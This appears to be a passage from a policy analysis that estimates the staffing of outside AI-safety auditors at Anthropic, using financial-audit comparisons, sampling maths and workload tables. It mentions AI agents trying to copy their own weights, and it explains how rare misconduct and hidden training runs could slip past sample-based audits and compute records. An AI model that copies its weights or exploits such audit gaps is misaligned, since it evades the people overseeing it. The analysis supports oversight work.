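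Financial audits provide a cost comparison. In 2024 Apple, with about $391 billion in revenue and 164,000 employees, paid its auditor, Ernst & Young, about $20 million. JPMorgan, with about $178 billion in revenue and 317,000 employees, paid PwC more than $70 million. The table's calculations are based on auditors charging $300 an hour and working 2,000 hours a year, and on a JPMorgan fee of $70 million. The rows for Anthropic use its $35 billion in revenue over the past year.

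| Outside check | Outside staff | Employees per outsider | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | 6 | 880 | 0.008% |
| AAL-3 team at Anthropic (proposed) | 18 | 290 | 0.034% |
| Financial audit of Apple, 2024 | 33 | 5,000 | 0.005% |
| Financial audit of JPMorgan, 2024 | 117 | 2,700 | 0.039% |
| Bank examiners at JPMorgan, 2012 | 110 | 2,400 | – |

We calculated all the ratios and the staff numbers for the two financial audits ourselves. For example, $20 million ÷ $300 ÷ 2,000 = 33 people for Apple.

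METR's team looks reasonable as a share of revenue or headcount, and an AAL-3 team would cost about the same share of revenue as JPMorgan's financial audit. But both comparisons overstate what the AI auditors can do. Accountants examine records that companies keep in a standard form, partly to make auditing possible. AI auditors often have to work out what records exist and build their own tests, so each of them can check less. The absolute number of auditors is therefore a better guide, and the numbers for financial audits fall within the range of the resident teams costed earlier. Apple's audit takes about 30 people, and JPMorgan's takes more than 100.

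Revenue is also a poor guide to how much auditing a company needs. JPMorgan had less than half of Apple's revenue but paid at least three and a half times as much for its audit. A bank's accounts depend on judgements about loans and trades that are hard to check, whereas Apple earns most of its money by selling devices. A frontier AI developer is like the bank in this respect, because its safety claims often depend on uncertain judgements about how a model will behave.

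### Whether auditors can rely on samples

Jacob Krell, a security specialist, said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, a view he bases partly on security audits of large organisations. In his experience, two auditors find real problems wherever they have time to look, and the rest of the result is "sampling error dressed up as assurance", according to Global Security Mag. He thinks Anthropic's commitment should be judged by whether it admits more embedded auditors as its models become more capable.

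The usual reply is that auditors never read everything. They draw samples, test whether the company's own controls work, and use the results of its internal checks. The mathematics of sampling supports this for common problems. If a fraction *f* of records contain a fault, a random sample of *n* records has this chance of including at least one faulty record:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

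If 1% of records are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record (own calculation: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That chance is almost the same whether the developer has 100,000 records or 100 million, so an auditor looking for common faults does not need more staff as the company grows.

Sampling works much less well for rare events. Suppose that ten of a million records show an AI agent trying to copy its own weights. A sample of 300 would have only a 0.3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 26% of the records, or 260,000 (own calculation: 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26). If the developer produced ten times as many records and still only ten showed an attempt, the auditor would have to read about 2.6 million.

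A targeted search can reduce this work, but only if auditors know what to look for. The sample must also be drawn from all the records. OpenAI's first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack was not drawn from all of them, so METR could not have used it to estimate how often agents misbehaved elsewhere.

Relying on the developer's internal work saves even more time. METR needed only two and a half people for its November study, partly because Anthropic's researchers had already collected years of data on their own progress. But published summaries of such work can mislead. After reading a private version of the August risk report and other internal data, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Auditors can therefore rely on a developer's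 safety team only if they can see its unpublished work and repeat part of it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest they would have to repeat much of it.

### Which parts of an audit grow with the developer

| Part of the audit | What determines the workload | Growth with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies, release decisions and board oversight | Number of policies and decision-makers | Very little |
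| Interviews | Number of separate teams | Slow |
| Tests of models | Number of releases and difficulty of the tasks | In step with releases |
| Security | Number of sites, suppliers and people with access | In step with headcount and data centres |
| Compute records | Number of chips and suppliers | In step with compute |
| Search for rare misconduct by AI agents | Amount of work the agents do | Almost as fast as that work |

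The last two rows are growing fastest. Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality, but quantity matters a great deal to an auditor who has to check the code. If the number of engineers has also grown 2.7-fold, the company produces about 22 times as much code as before (own calculation: 8 × 2.7). Claude now writes more than 90% of the contributions, so few people may have read the code closely before an auditor sees it.

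Compute records become harder to check as a developer grows, because the same percentage error can hide a larger training run. In the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 chips, 1% of a year's computing was enough for a month-long run on 12,000 chips. Anthropic's deal with Google alone covers up to a million chips, Cape Fear Advisors reports. With a million chips, 1% would be enough for a month-long run on 120,000 chips, and an auditor would have to account for 99.9% of the compute to rule out a run on 12,000 (own calculation). The auditor would also need records from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which Anthropic does not control.

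To see how these differences affect the number of auditors, suppose that an 18-person team has six members whose work stays constant, six whose work grows with releases, and six whose work grows with compute. Suppose also that the developer's releases double over the next year, while its compute grows about fourfold and its revenue 13-fold, the rates at which Anthropic's compute bill and revenue grew in the past year.

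Own calculation:

- If each part grows with its own workload: 6 + (6 × 2) + (6 × 4) = 42 people
- If AI does all the extra work that comes with more compute: 6 + (6 × 2) + 6 = 24 people, plus the cost of tokens
- If the whole team grew with revenue: 18 × 13 = 234 people

The equal split is an assumption, but revenue would be a poor basis for staffing under almost any split. Staff for a team of 42 would cost about $20 million a year (own calculation: 42 × $470,000), less than Anthropic spends on compute in five hours at the third-quarter rate. Finding 24 more qualified people would be much harder than paying them, since they would equal a quarter to almost half of the technical auditors now working outside government.
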